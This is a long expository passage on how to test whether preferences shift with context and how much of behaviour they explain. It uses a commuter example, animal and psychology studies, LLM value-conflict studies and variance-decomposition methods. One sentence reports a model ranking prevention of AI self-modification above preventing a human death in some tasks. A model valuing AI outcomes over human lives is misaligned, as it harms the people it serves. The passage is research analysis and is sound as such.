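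Researchers could test this by combining steering with Zhou and Ackerman's competition. They would strengthen the direction while the model reads about the sponsor's outcome, check that the model now chooses that outcome over others, and have judges compare the essays without knowing which were steered. If the model's choices reversed but its essays stayed the same, the preference would affect what the model picks but not how well it writes. If the essays improved, they would need to rule out a general effect on the writing by steering along random directions of the same length and by strengthening the preference for an outcome that doesn't depend on the essay.

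A large enough α can take a model's activations far outside their usual range, where its behaviour may be a poor guide to how it normally works. To learn how much the preference contributes in ordinary use, researchers should keep the changes no larger than the natural differences in activations between options the model likes and options it doesn't.

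## Testing whether priorities shift with the situation

The commuter seems to put speed first on dry mornings and comfort first on wet ones. The weights fitted earlier explain this without any change in her priorities, because cycling soaks her only when it rains. They also predict that she will cycle on 50% of wet mornings if roadworks delay the bus so that cycling saves 20 minutes instead of 10.

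### Ten more minutes in the rain

Suppose there are 40 such mornings and she cycles on 10 of them, or 25%. Her log-odds of cycling are then −1.10. On ordinary wet mornings, they were −1.39. The extra 10 minutes have hardly moved her:

weight of a minute when wet = (−1.10 + 1.39) / 10 = 0.029

On dry mornings a minute had a weight of 0.139, so it seems to count about a fifth as much in the rain. On wet mornings alone, rain lowers her log-odds by 1.67, which is 58 times the new weight of a minute. Avoiding a soaking therefore looks worth 58 minutes to her instead of 20.

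Chance could explain the gap between 25% and the predicted 50%, but this is unlikely. If the original record covers 100 dry mornings and 100 wet ones, the gap is just over two standard errors. More erratic choices in bad weather can't explain it on their own. With 20 minutes at stake, the fixed weights make the two options equally good, so the prediction stays at 50% however erratic the choices are.

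One set of weights fits everything so far if she also enjoys cycling for its own sake, which the figure of 0.139 leaves out. In this set, a minute counts 0.029 in any weather, enjoyment adds 1.10 and rain subtracts 2.77. These weights give 80% cycling on dry mornings, 20% on ordinary wet mornings and 25% on wet mornings with roadworks, without any shift in her priorities.

Dry mornings with roadworks can distinguish between the two readings. The single set of weights predicts that she will cycle on 84% of them, while the shifting weights predict 94%. Even if both predictions were exact, a tester would need about 55 such mornings for the difference between them to equal two standard errors.

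Both readings depend on the second 10 minutes mattering to her as much as the first. If she has no use for more than 10, she will still cycle on about 80% of dry mornings with roadworks, and again her priorities will not have shifted. A tester should also check that it rained no harder on wet mornings with roadworks than on other wet mornings.

### When a new description explains nothing

Suppose she does cycle on 94% of those dry mornings, so that time does count for less in the rain. This may be because her manager excuses late arrivals on wet days. She would then dislike a reprimand as much as ever, but being late in the rain wouldn't lead to one.

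A theorist can always find a description of this kind. Write f(x) for the features of an option x and w(s) for the weights in a situation s:

V(x, s) = w(s) · f(x)

The right-hand side describes weights that shift with the situation, while the left-hand side describes one unchanging preference over options-in-situations, such as "the bus in the rain". Both give every option the same number on every morning, so no record of choices can be evidence for one over the other.

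Philosophers run into this problem when they judge whether somebody is consistent. In 1991, John Broome described a traveller named Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But if the choice were between mountaineering and staying at home, he would go mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. These preferences form a cycle, unless staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different option from staying at home after turning down Rome. Broome allows us to treat them as different options only if it is rational to prefer one to the other.

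Broome's rule stops consistency from becoming trivial, but it doesn't suit someone who wants to know what causes behaviour, because people respond to things that no rational person would care about, such as the order of a list. A tester instead needs a rule that whoever adds a feature to the description should predict beforehand how it will affect choices in situations nobody has recorded.

A description that gives "the bus on a wet Tuesday in March with roadworks" its own number fails this test because it fits every past morning perfectly but can't be used to predict the next one. The explanation involving the manager passes because how much lateness matters can vary independently of the rain. On a wet morning with an important client waiting, a minute should count 0.139 again. On a dry morning when the manager is away, it should count for little. If the rain itself lowers the weight of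 time, the client and the manager's absence should make no difference.

The restaurant example in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (2020) shows how a model can express such a rule. A diner starts with weights of −1 for price, 1 for speed and 1 for the wine list. If the choice is between a burger bar and a taco stand, the weight for speed rises to 2 and the weight for wine falls to 0. If it is between a steakhouse and the burger bar, the weights don't change. Under this rule, speed counts for more when the available restaurants are cheap and wine counts for more when they are expensive, so the rule also predicts the weights for sets of restaurants the diner has never faced.

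A tester could compare models of the commuter by fitting each one to her choices on autumn mornings and scoring it by the probability it gives to her winter choices. The autumn scores aren't enough, because a model with separate weights for wet and dry mornings will always fit the autumn choices at least as well as a model with one set of weights. If the model with separate weights also predicts her winter choices better, the difference between wet and dry mornings is probably real. Snow is a harder test for that model because it has no weights for snowy mornings. A model that ties the weight of time to how serious it would be to be late can predict her choices in snow without being refitted.

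### What might move the weights

Bodily need is the most familiar cause of shifting priorities. Given the same food and water, an animal puts water first when thirsty and food first when hungry. If the weight an animal gives to something depends on how much its body lacks it, a new shortage should raise that thing's priority at once, even if the animal has always avoided it.

In a study published in 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that the appearance of a lever meant a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and the rats learned to back away from the lever. The researchers then gave them injections that made them short of salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it before tasting the salt again. Past choices alone would have predicted more avoidance, so this is a successful prediction in a new situation.

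A change in need does not always change behaviour directly. Bernard Balleine found in 1992 that rats trained to press a lever for food while hungry kept pressing once they were full, unless they had previously eaten that food when full. The rats apparently had to learn that the food was worth less to them when they weren't hungry.

Dietrich and List put the change in what the chooser attends to. In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) base preferences on "motivationally salient" properties, and allow preferences to change as new properties become salient. We can write their idea as

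x ≽ y in context K exactly when P(x) ∩ M(K) ≥ P(y) ∩ M(K)

Here P(x) is the set of properties that option x has, and M(K) is the set of properties that matter to the chooser in context K. Their overlap, P(x) ∩ M(K), is the set of x's properties that matter in that context. The relation ≥ ranks such sets and stays fixed, while only M(K) changes with the context.

Because the ranking of bundles is fixed, two contexts that make the same properties salient must produce the same preferences over the same bundles. A hired scooter is as fast as the bicycle and just as exposed to the rain. If only speed and dryness matter to the commuter, she should treat the scooter like the bicycle the first time she sees one. Dietrich and List suggest recombining properties in this way to predict choices in unobserved contexts. Schwarz notes that multi-attribute utility theory, a standard tool in decision analysis,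 already represents an option as a list of properties, so their model is not the only one that can make this prediction. The model's more distinctive idea is that a property can stop affecting preferences altogether.

Their model also allows a property to depend on the context, such as whether an option conforms to the local social norm. "Late enough to annoy the manager" is another such property. The model could therefore explain the commuter's wet mornings in two ways. She might stop thinking about speed when it rains, or she might always care about not annoying the manager, who minds lateness only on dry days. The client meeting distinguishes these explanations here too, as long as the meeting itself doesn't remind her of the time.

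Asking someone which reasons she had in mind would help show whether her priorities shifted with the situation, but it would not settle the question. *Preference Based on Reasons* (Osherson and Weinstein, 2012) defines preferences relative to the reasons a person brings to mind, so she may prefer to buy a fire alarm when she considers safety and prefer not to when she considers cost. The paper adds that the reasons that come to mind do not always govern the choice.

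Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, explains shifting priorities as a result of learning. When an action leads to a reward, the learner becomes more likely to act similarly in similar circumstances. Over time this builds up "shards", influences on decisions that become active in situations like those where the learner acquired them. If the commuter learned to hurry in a job with strict summer shifts, bright mornings might make her hurry years later, even on a day off. An account based on need or on the consequences of lateness wouldn't predict this. To test shard theory's explanation, an experimenter would have to control what the learner was rewarded for and where.

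In 2023, Turner and colleagues studied a neural network that had learned to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese, which in training was always near the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. It was more likely to choose the cheese if the cheese was close to where the two routes split. They could also alter the network's activations so that the mouse largely ignored the cheese and still headed for the corner. This supports the idea that separate influences shape behaviour and that their strength depends on the situation, though a small network in a maze is weak evidence about people.

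### Preferences in conflict

Some theorists go further and treat preferences as sub-agents that compete for control. Suppose Bob is a vegan who also thinks of himself as a good family member. His veganism affects his shopping every day, but his wish for family harmony rarely does. The two preferences conflict at Christmas, when his family cooks him chicken.

If Bob's weights simply shift at the dinner table, his choice there need not affect what he does after the meal. On the sub-agent view, the losing preference continues to affect his behaviour. If he eats the chicken, he feels guilty and gives money to an animal charity. If he refuses it, he spends the rest of the holiday being unusually helpful to his parents.

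A researcher could test for this by serving a random half of a group of vegans a vegan meal at home and the other half chicken, and later giving everyone a sum to divide between an animal charity and a present for their parents. Those served chicken should give more to the charity if they ate the chicken, or more to their parents if they refused it. This would be only moderate evidence for sub-agents, because a single agent who wants to be a decent vegan over the whole year would also make up for a lapse. The view also needs a rule for how the sub-agents interact, since some set of sub-agents under some rule could produce almost any pattern of choices.

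One proposal in agent foundations supplies such a rule by giving every part of an agent a veto. Suppose one part of the commuter cares only about speed and another only about staying dry. On a wet morning, the first part blocks any switch from the bicycle to the bus, and the second blocks any switch from the bus to the bicycle. She therefore carries on with whatever she has started, riding if she has wheeled the bicycle out and waiting if she is at the bus stop.

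The model is inspired by a market in which traders accept only exchanges that leave them no worse off. An outsider who sees only the market's total holdings can't tell which trades it will accept, because that also depends on who owns what, a hidden internal state produced by the market's history.

A commuter who merely tends to repeat herself would also stay with the option she had started, but she would do so in any weather. If two parts of her hold vetoes, her starting point should matter only on wet mornings, when speed and dryness conflict. On dry mornings, the bicycle is faster and no less comfortable, so she should choose it whichever option she started with. A tester could vary the starting point by asking a neighbour to leave the bicycle by the front door on randomly chosen days.

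The proposal's author later accepted a theoretical objection to vetoes. Both parts might do better by making a deal, for example to cycle in drizzle and take the bus in downpours, and parts that could make and keep such deals would not stay stuck. The objection is stronger for companies and clever machines than for whatever parts a tired commuter may have.

Hidden states matter in some animals. In 2023, Ethan Richman and colleagues let mice that were both hungry and thirsty choose repeatedly between food and water. The mice chose one for a run of trials, then switched abruptly to the other at moments the experimenters could not predict from the choices on offer. Activity across the brain before a trial helped predict which one a mouse would choose. A model with steady weights and independent noise on each trial would correctly give how often the mice chose each option on average but miss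 the runs.

### People across situations

Psychologists have argued for decades about how consistent people's behaviour is across situations. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. Children who were dishonest on one test were only slightly more likely to be dishonest on another, with an average correlation of about 0.23. In 1968, Walter Mischel reviewed this and later work and concluded that correlations between behaviour in different situations rarely exceeded 0.30. Many readers took this to mean that character hardly matters.

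Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that single actions are poor measures of anything. A child may cheat on one test because the answers happened to be visible. Averaging removes much of this noise. If single measures correlate at r, then averages of k such measures should correlate at

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If single tests correlate at 0.23, averages of nine tests should correlate at 0.73. A child's general honesty is therefore much more stable than single tests suggest. But this stability doesn't make it easier to predict whether the child will cheat on the next test, which is what the claim about priorities is about.

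David Funder and Daniel Ozer replied differently in 1983, by converting the results of some famous experiments on the power of situations into correlations. These included Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience and the finding that people are less likely to help when other bystanders are present. The correlations fell between about 0.36 and 0.42, not far above Mischel's limit for character. Typical situational effects may well be smaller, since Funder and Ozer had picked famous experiments. A 2003 review of a century of social psychology found an average correlation of 0.21. So the fact that character predicts behaviour weakly is not evidence that situations predict it well.

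A low correlation between situations can also occur when each person's behaviour shifts in an orderly way. Suppose one child is aggressive when other children tease him and calm when adults tell him off, and another child does the reverse. Their behaviour doesn't correlate positively across the two situations, yet each child may be entirely predictable.

Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright looked for such patterns in a 1994 study. They recorded how children at a summer camp behaved over six weeks in five kinds of situation, including teasing by another child, praise from an adult and punishment by an adult. For each situation, they measured how far a child differed from the other children, so that the child's profile across situations didn't just reflect that teasing makes most children angrier. They then divided each child's record in half and compared the profiles from the two halves.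 The average correlation was about 0.47 for verbal aggression and lower for some other behaviours. In 1995, Mischel and Shoda built a theory of personality around these "if-then" profiles.

This is some of the best human evidence that differences in behaviour between situations recur, but it doesn't establish that priorities produce them. A child who shouts when teased may care more than others about his standing, may expect the teasing to get worse if he keeps quiet, or may have a habit of shouting. Telling these explanations apart requires the methods that separate the commuter's dislike of rain from her beliefs about it. For instance, an adult could promise to step in whenever there was teasing, which should calm a child who expects it to get worse more than one who shouts out of habit.

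### A new situation or just new words

For a language model, the situation usually consists of text, so it is hard to change the situation without also changing the words. Models' choices can change with the wording even when the meaning stays the same. People's preferences can also depend on how they are asked. For example, they may choose one of two bets but put a higher price on the other. A change in a model's choices should therefore count as a shift in priorities only if it is larger than the changes that rewording alone produces.

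*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) measures how often models' choices change when the situation stays the same. Three leading models chose between two recommendations for a patient. Repeating the same question changed about 3% of their choices, and paraphrasing it changed fewer than 9% on average. So if a new situation changes 7% of choices, that is more than repetition would change, but possibly no more than a paraphrase would.

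In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared the principles that models endorse with the choices they make in particular cases. They wrote 23 general questions and several concrete scenarios for each, changing one factor at a time, such as the gender of a name or the certainty of an outcome. They used ten paraphrases of each general question to estimate how often a model endorsed a principle, and its choices in the scenarios to estimate how often it followed that principle. The average gap was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one question, GPT-4.1 had a gap of 1, the largest possible.

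These gaps are large, but many of them need not involve a shift in priorities. One general question was whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In the scenarios, a car could swerve to avoid five pedestrians but would then hit one other person, or two. A model with a fixed view about the value of lives might accept one death and reject two. Another general question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. In the scenarios for that question, the model was told that it was Peter, earning $80,000 a year, and was asked which of two women he liked. A sensible respondent could answer these differently, because the first is about other people and the second is about an invented man. Nottingham, in a review of work on stated and revealed preferences, objects to the Peter scenario because it treats the model as a person. She also objects to counting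 a forced choice between "he" and "she" for a nurse or an engineer as gender bias.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of situation and wording more directly. Five models chose between pairs of countries on six questions, such as which has better "vibes" and which has a higher life expectancy. The models chose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The table shows how often each kind of change significantly altered the choices of Llama 3.3 70B.

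| What changed | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Writing task | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Randomness of the output | 8 of 150 (5%) |

Changing the randomness had about as much effect as we would expect by chance, given the test's 5% threshold. The writing task clearly mattered more than the wording. All five models moved towards countries of the Global North when they had no task, and towards the Global South when they were writing a video script.

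It is less clear that the models' preferences changed. Across all five models, the writing task altered 40% of comparisons on matters of taste, but also 31% of those on life expectancy and democracy, which the researchers classed as objective. A new preference shouldn't change a model's answer about which country has the higher life expectancy. The answers may partly have reflected predictions of what readers of a Reddit post or a school essay would expect. Trhlik and colleagues say they did not try to separate changes in a model's preferences from changes in its prediction of what the user wants.

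The same researchers fitted utilities to choices among 50 outcomes, including money, deaths prevented and changes to the AI itself. The overall ranking hardly changed from task to task, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. Exchange rates between outcomes changed much more: for the median pair, the highest rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. Some of this gap is noise, because five imprecise estimates will differ even if nothing has shifted. But some important changes in ranking also occurred. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay, but it did so for no region in three of the other four tasks.

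The same model's priorities can thus be stable or unstable, depending on how finely we measure them. We will find that the model prefers saving a life to gaining a dollar in every task, but that how many dollars it treats a life as worth depends on the task.

Another way to tell a shift from noise is to look at the whole spread of answers. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) treats a model's answers as points on a map of human values and measures how widely they scatter and where their centre lies. Random variation should widen the scatter but leave the centre in place. Situational prompts moved the centre as well. A leading phrase could also move it, so each situation still needs to be tested with several wordings. If the centre moves in the same direction under all of them, the cause is more likely to be the situation than the wording.

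A model's judgments can shift with the situation and still reflect a shallow reading of it. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that context changed most models' moral judgments by more than unstable prompts could explain. But large models often overreacted to particular words and kept the same judgment in scenarios where people change their minds considerably. A tester can check for overreaction to a word by keeping the word but removing the circumstance it stands for, for example by mentioning an emergency that ended last year.

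### Conflicts left out of the fitting

Testers can also check whether results from some conflicts between values predict results from others. They should choose the conflicts beforehand, or they may report only those in which priorities seem to shift. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) takes its conflicts from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten basic values in a circle with opposed values on opposite sides. This yields 12 pairs, such as power and concern for everyone's welfare.

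In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) looked inside five language models for a structure that different value conflicts share. They gave each value a position in the model's activations and used the difference between two positions to predict which value would win. For example, positions learned from conflicts between helpfulness and honesty, and between helpfulness and harmlessness, can be used to predict whether honesty or harmlessness would win when those two conflict.

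The predictions' average score on pairs whose outcomes had not been used to make them was between 0.69 and 0.81, depending on the model. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. If each conflict had its own rule, these scores should have been near 0.5. The predictions were weaker for conflicts between two protective values than for conflicts that involved helpfulness or autonomy. The models therefore seem to have priorities that partly carry over from one conflict to another but also depend on the particular case.

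### Taking weights from one game to another

The most direct way to test whether weights shift is to estimate them in several situations, then test each set in the others. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) did this with Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The models played three games with a scripted partner whose rule they were given. In one, players contribute to a common good. In another, they risk a loss if their joint contribution is too small. In the third, they draw on a shared resource that can collapse.

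All three games have the same kinds of outcome, so the researchers could use one utility function throughout:

U = m × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − q × payoff gap + e × environment

The weights m, q and e measure how much money, equality and the environment count, and their sizes add up to 1. The number a is the partner's share of the weight on money. The researchers estimated these weights together with several sources of error, including short-sighted planning, a tendency to repeat the last action and random lapses.

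To see what a does, suppose that a token contributed to the common good costs a player 1, returns 0.4 to her and gives her partner 0.8. She loses 0.6 and the partner gains 0.8. If nothing else matters to her, she should contribute when

a × 0.8 > (1 − a) × 0.6

which holds if a is above about 0.43. The models also completed a separate set of 15 questionnaires and allocation tasks, ten of them established and five designed for the study. There, all three had an a of about 0.5, so they should have contributed. In the games, their a was close to zero. They also gave the environment much less weight in the games than in the questionnaires.

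This looks like a large shift in priorities. Poor planning can't explain all of it, because even in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than the questionnaires predicted. But the models may have taken the questionnaires as tests of generosity and the games as games, in which players usually try to win. If so, their beliefs about what the user wanted may have differed between the two.

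The researchers also gave the models 24 characters with different priorities. When they told a model to care only about the environment, the estimated weight on the environment should have been 1. It averaged 0.88 in the common-good game, 0.99 in the game with a risk of loss and 0.42 in the shared-resource game. The instruction may have had less influence in the shared-resource game, or the game may have been bad at revealing the weight. Restraint in using the resource often protects a player's own earnings as well as the environment, so an agent who cares about money and one who cares about the environment will often make the same choice.

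Abels and colleagues next used all the weights and errors they had estimated for a model in one game to predict its choices in another, without refitting. In most cases the predictions were at least as accurate as those of an ideal planner with the priorities in the instructions, so the estimates were still useful in a different game. Estimates from the game with a risk of loss best predicted choices in the other two.

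The ideal planner is easy to beat, though, because it almost never makes mistakes and so gives very low probabilities to the choices of a model that sometimes does. Much of the similarity between games also comes from the characters. A model told to play a miser or a saint will look consistent if it follows its instructions in both games, whatever its own priorities are. However, estimates of how much a character cared about equality often agreed better between games than with the instructions, which suggests that the models departed from their instructions in similar ways each time.

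A researcher could test whether priorities shift between games by predicting the same held-out choices twice, once with weights from another game and once with weights refitted to this one. Both predictions should use this game's own error estimates. If refitting barely improves the predictions, one set of weights is enough. If it improves them a lot, the priorities or the model's understanding of the game has changed. Abels and colleagues used only one wording for each game and each character. The researcher should therefore also rewrite each game several times and check that the refitted weights differ more between games than between versions of the same game.

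## Estimating how much of the behaviour preferences account for

Suppose an experiment has shown that coming to like cycling makes people cycle more. This result doesn't yet support a statement such as "preferences account for 60% of cycling". Researchers usually get such percentages by estimating how much of the variation in behaviour a preference, or a model built on preferences, explains.

### Variance explained and completeness

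Score each of the commuter's mornings as 1 if she cycles and 0 if she takes the bus. If half the mornings are wet, she cycles on 50% of them overall. Someone who doesn't know the weather does best by predicting 0.5 every day. The average squared error of that prediction is 0.25, which is the variance of her behaviour. Someone who predicts 0.8 on dry mornings and 0.2 on wet ones has an average squared error of 0.16. The variance explained is the proportion of the original error that the better prediction removes:

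(0.25 − 0.16) / 0.25 = 36%

When one measure predicts another along a straight line, the share of variance it accounts for is the square of their correlation. Mischel gave a correlation of 0.3 as a limit for behaviour in different situations, which corresponds to 9% of the variance.

The 36% depends on how often it rains as well as on how the commuter responds to rain. If only one morning in ten were wet and she behaved as she does now on wet and dry mornings, the weather would explain 17% of the variance. Her dislike of rain is the same every morning, so it can't by itself account for any difference between mornings, and the 36% isn't its share. Her dislike does explain why the weather affects whether she takes the bus. To calculate a preference's share, we need cases in which the preference differs, such as a group of people with different tastes.

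The other 64% may look like a failure of the model, but nobody could do better knowing only whether the morning was wet. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, therefore compare a model with the best prediction anyone could make from the recorded features:

completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − irreducible error)

The irreducible error is the error that remains after the best possible prediction. The weights fitted to the commuter's record reproduce both of her percentages, so the model is 100% complete even though it explains only 36% of the variance. Suppose an observer also records how hard it rains. With the earlier rates of 35% in drizzle and 5% in equally common downpours, the irreducible error falls to 0.149. The model's completeness then drops to 89%, although its predictions haven't changed.

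Fudenberg and colleagues applied the measure to cumulative prospect theory, a model of risky choice in which people distort probabilities. Their data came from 179 students in Zurich, who valued each of 50 lotteries by stating the lowest certain payment they would prefer to it. The naive rule predicted that students would value a lottery at its average payout. To estimate the irreducible error, the researchers predicted each held-out valuation from the average valuation of the same lottery in the rest of the data.

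| Prediction | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout | 103.81 | 0% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 68.43 | 92% |
| Best possible from the lottery alone | 65.58 | 100% |

Prospect theory removes only 34% of the naive error, but this is 92% of what any model could remove using the lotteries alone. Most of the remaining error occurs because different students value the same lottery differently. The researchers also sorted students into three groups using their answers to five lotteries, then predicted valuations of the other 45. With this extra information, the irreducible error was 55.45. Prospect theory, fitted separately to each group, had an error of 57.14, which made it 96% complete.

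According to *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), several studies have found economic models to be nearly complete in the studies' own data, although machine learning might beat them with more data. Restrictiveness measures whether a model could have fitted almost any behaviour. If it could, a high completeness score is less impressive.

The 92% covers only departures from the naive rule, which already assumes that the students want money and value a lottery at its average payout. It is therefore not the share of their valuations that preferences account for. To measure the full effect of preferences, a tester needs a starting point that doesn't assume any. Prospect theory's distorted probabilities may also be mistakes rather than preferences.

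The theory can even be wrong about how people arrive at their valuations. It assumes that the weight people give to a prize's probability depends on how the prize ranks among the others. Bernheim and Sprenger (2019), in *Direct Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, changed the ranks and found no evidence that the relative weights responded, with estimated changes between −3% and +3%. The Zurich lotteries couldn't have revealed this problem because each had only two prizes, and for such lotteries the cumulative theory is equivalent to the original prospect theory, which doesn't assume that weights depend on rank.

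Completeness also varies with the situations tested. In one model of how people play unfamiliar games, players differ in how many steps ahead they reason about each other. Fudenberg and colleagues found that this model was 68% complete for games in which no option was always worse than another, but 97% complete for games in which one option was clearly the best reply to an opponent choosing at random.

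### Two towns with the same cyclists

Differences between people raise a further problem. Suppose people cycle on 80% of mornings if they like cycling and own a bicycle, and never cycle otherwise. In each of two towns, half of the people who own a bicycle like cycling, and so do half of those who don't. In Highbridge 90% of people own a bicycle, and in Lowford 10% do.

In Highbridge, people who like cycling ride on 72% of mornings on average, including the one in ten who have no bicycle. People who don't like it never ride. The town average is 36%, so each group's average differs from it by 0.36, and the variance due to liking is 0.36² = 0.1296. The total variance in people's cycling rates is 0.1584, so liking accounts for 82% of it. By the same calculation, bicycle ownership accounts for 9%. The remaining 9% is the interaction between liking and ownership, which is the variation that we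 can't reproduce by adding their average effects.

| Share of the variance between people | Highbridge | Lowford |
|---|---|---|
| Liking cycling | 82% | 5% |
| Owning a bicycle | 9% | 47% |
| Interaction | 9% | 47% |

Liking cycling has the same effect in both towns. It raises the cycling rate of bicycle owners from 0 to 0.8 and doesn't affect anyone else. It accounts for a smaller share in Lowford only because fewer people there own a bicycle.

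The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, made this point about genes and environments. If two men lay bricks, we can measure what each contributed to the wall by counting his bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks won't tell us who built more of the wall. Similarly, we can't say how many inches of a man's height came from his genes. Researchers tried to avoid this problem by asking what proportion of the *differences* in height came from differences in genes. Lewontin thought they had replaced the original question with another, almost without noticing.

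His argument, applied to the two towns, runs as follows:

1. An analysis of variance compares averages, such as the average cycling rate of everyone who likes cycling.
2. When causes interact, the average effect of one depends on how common the others are. In Highbridge, liking raises the average rate by 72 percentage points, and in Lowford by 8.
3. The shares therefore describe a particular population at a particular time, even if the causes work the same way everywhere.
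4. So the shares alone can't tell us what would happen if the population changed.

In Lowford, ownership and the interaction account for about 95% of the variance, and liking accounts for the other 5%. Giving everyone a bicycle would nevertheless make the variance more than five times as large, because half the town would then ride on 80% of mornings and the other half would still never ride. Planners therefore can't use these shares to predict how much variance a change would remove. Lewontin describes the same effect in genetics, where holding the environment constant can increase the total variation.

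He proposed studying the norm of reaction instead, which is a table of the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. For the cyclists, the table has four entries, 0.8 for people who like cycling and own a bicycle and 0 for the other three combinations. Anyone who has this table and knows how many people of each kind live in a town can work out the shares for that town. The shares alone are not enough to recover the table.

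The shares are still useful despite Lewontin's criticism. A shopkeeper who can ask each customer only one question to guess who cycles should ask about liking in Highbridge and ownership in Lowford. But the shares need careful labels. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticises Lewontin's examples for not separating statistical effects from measurable factors. A tester could make a similar mistake by labelling lasting differences between commuters as preferences without measuring any preference, when the differences may arise because some commuters live further from work.

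### When causes add

*Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober, 2010) discusses a case in which we can sensibly ask which cause contributed more. Gravity and electricity may both accelerate a particle, and physicists can calculate each force from its own law. Suppose gravity alone would accelerate the particle by 3 metres per second squared, and electricity alone by 1 in the same direction. Together they accelerate it by 4, and gravity contributes three quarters of that.

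If a person likes cycling and owns a bicycle, we can't divide her cycling into separate contributions from each. Neither her liking nor her bicycle would produce any cycling alone, but together they produce a rate of 0.8.

Even when causes add, percentages can mislead. If the electrical force pointed the other way, the particle's acceleration would be 2 and gravity's share would be 150%. Giving the two amounts, 3 and −1, is clearer.

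Even when causes add, so that each makes a definite contribution to an individual's behaviour, their shares of the variance depend on the population. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, show that when independent causes add, each one's share depends on how much its contribution varies. Suppose that liking cycling and living near a cycle path are independent, that each adds 0.4 to anybody's cycling rate, and that half the people in a town like cycling. If half the town lives near a path, liking cycling accounts for 50% of the variance. If 90% of the town does, liking cycling accounts for 74%, although it still adds exactly 0.4 to the rate of each person who likes it.

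### Dividing up the interaction

One reply to Lewontin is to share out the interaction by a fixed rule. Shapley values, which come from economics, divide what a team produces among its members, and they can divide the explained variance between liking and ownership in the same way.

The Shapley value of liking cycling is the average gain in explained variance from learning who likes cycling, taken over two orders: before and after learning who owns a bicycle. In Highbridge, learning who likes cycling explains 82% of the variance if we learn it first. If we already know who owns a bicycle, it raises the explained variance from 9% to 100%, a gain of 91 percentage points. The average is about 86%. In Lowford, the gains are 5 and 53 points, so the Shapley value is 29%. When the factors are independent, this method always divides an interaction equally between the factors involved.

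Owen and Prieur recommend Shapley values because no other method satisfies all four of the following conditions. The shares must add up to the total. Two factors that always add the same amount must get the same share, and a factor that never adds anything must get nothing. If we combine two totals, each factor's share of the combined total must be the sum of its shares of the two.

These conditions are attractive, but they aren't facts about cyclists. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (Cho and Joseph, 2026) builds on a rival rule that Herin and colleagues proposed in 2024. With two factors, this rule divides the whole variance in proportion to the share we could no longer explain if we didn't know each one. In Highbridge that share is 91% for liking and 18% for ownership, so liking gets 91/109 of the variance, or about 83%.

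| Rule for calculating the share of liking | Highbridge | Lowford |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the interaction | 82% | 5% |
| Split the interaction equally (Shapley) | 86% | 29% |
| Divide in proportion to the losses | 83% | 36% |
| Give liking the whole interaction | 91% | 53% |

Every row uses the same cycling rates, so further observations of the cyclists could not tell us which row is right. The choice of rule makes little difference in Highbridge but a large one in Lowford. A tester who reports only that liking accounts for 29% of the variance in Lowford is therefore giving a figure that depends on the choice of rule as well as on the behaviour.

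The rules differ more when the factors are correlated. Suppose that only liking cycling affects whether people cycle, and that its correlation with subscribing to a cycling magazine is 0.9. The subscription's Shapley value is about 40% because it helps us predict who cycles, even though cancelling it wouldn't stop anyone cycling. The proportional rule gives it 0%, because it doesn't improve our predictions once we know who likes cycling. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) adds that we can't use Shapley values to distinguish an interaction between factors from a correlation between them.

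People who like cycling also tend to buy bicycles. In the extreme case, everyone who likes cycling owns one and nobody else does. Liking and ownership then predict cycling equally well, and each has a Shapley value of 50%. But someone who dislikes cycling and inherits a bicycle will leave it in the shed, whereas someone who comes to like cycling will buy one and ride it. Shapley values divide credit for predictions, so we can't use them to work out which of these changes would get more people cycling.

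### What a change would do

Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, proposes to measure a cause by the difference it makes:

causal strength = E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W)

Here E is the effect, C₁ is the actual level of the cause, C₀ is the alternative we compare it with, and W stands for the background conditions, which must be the same in both terms. For someone in either town who likes cycling and owns a bicycle, the causal strength of liking cycling, compared with not liking it, is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. For someone without a bicycle, it is zero.

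We can also apply the measure to whole towns by comparing the average cycling rate now with the rate after a change.

| Change | Highbridge | Lowford |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone comes to like cycling | 36% to 72% | 4% to 8% |
| Everyone gets a bicycle | 36% to 40% | 4% to 40% |

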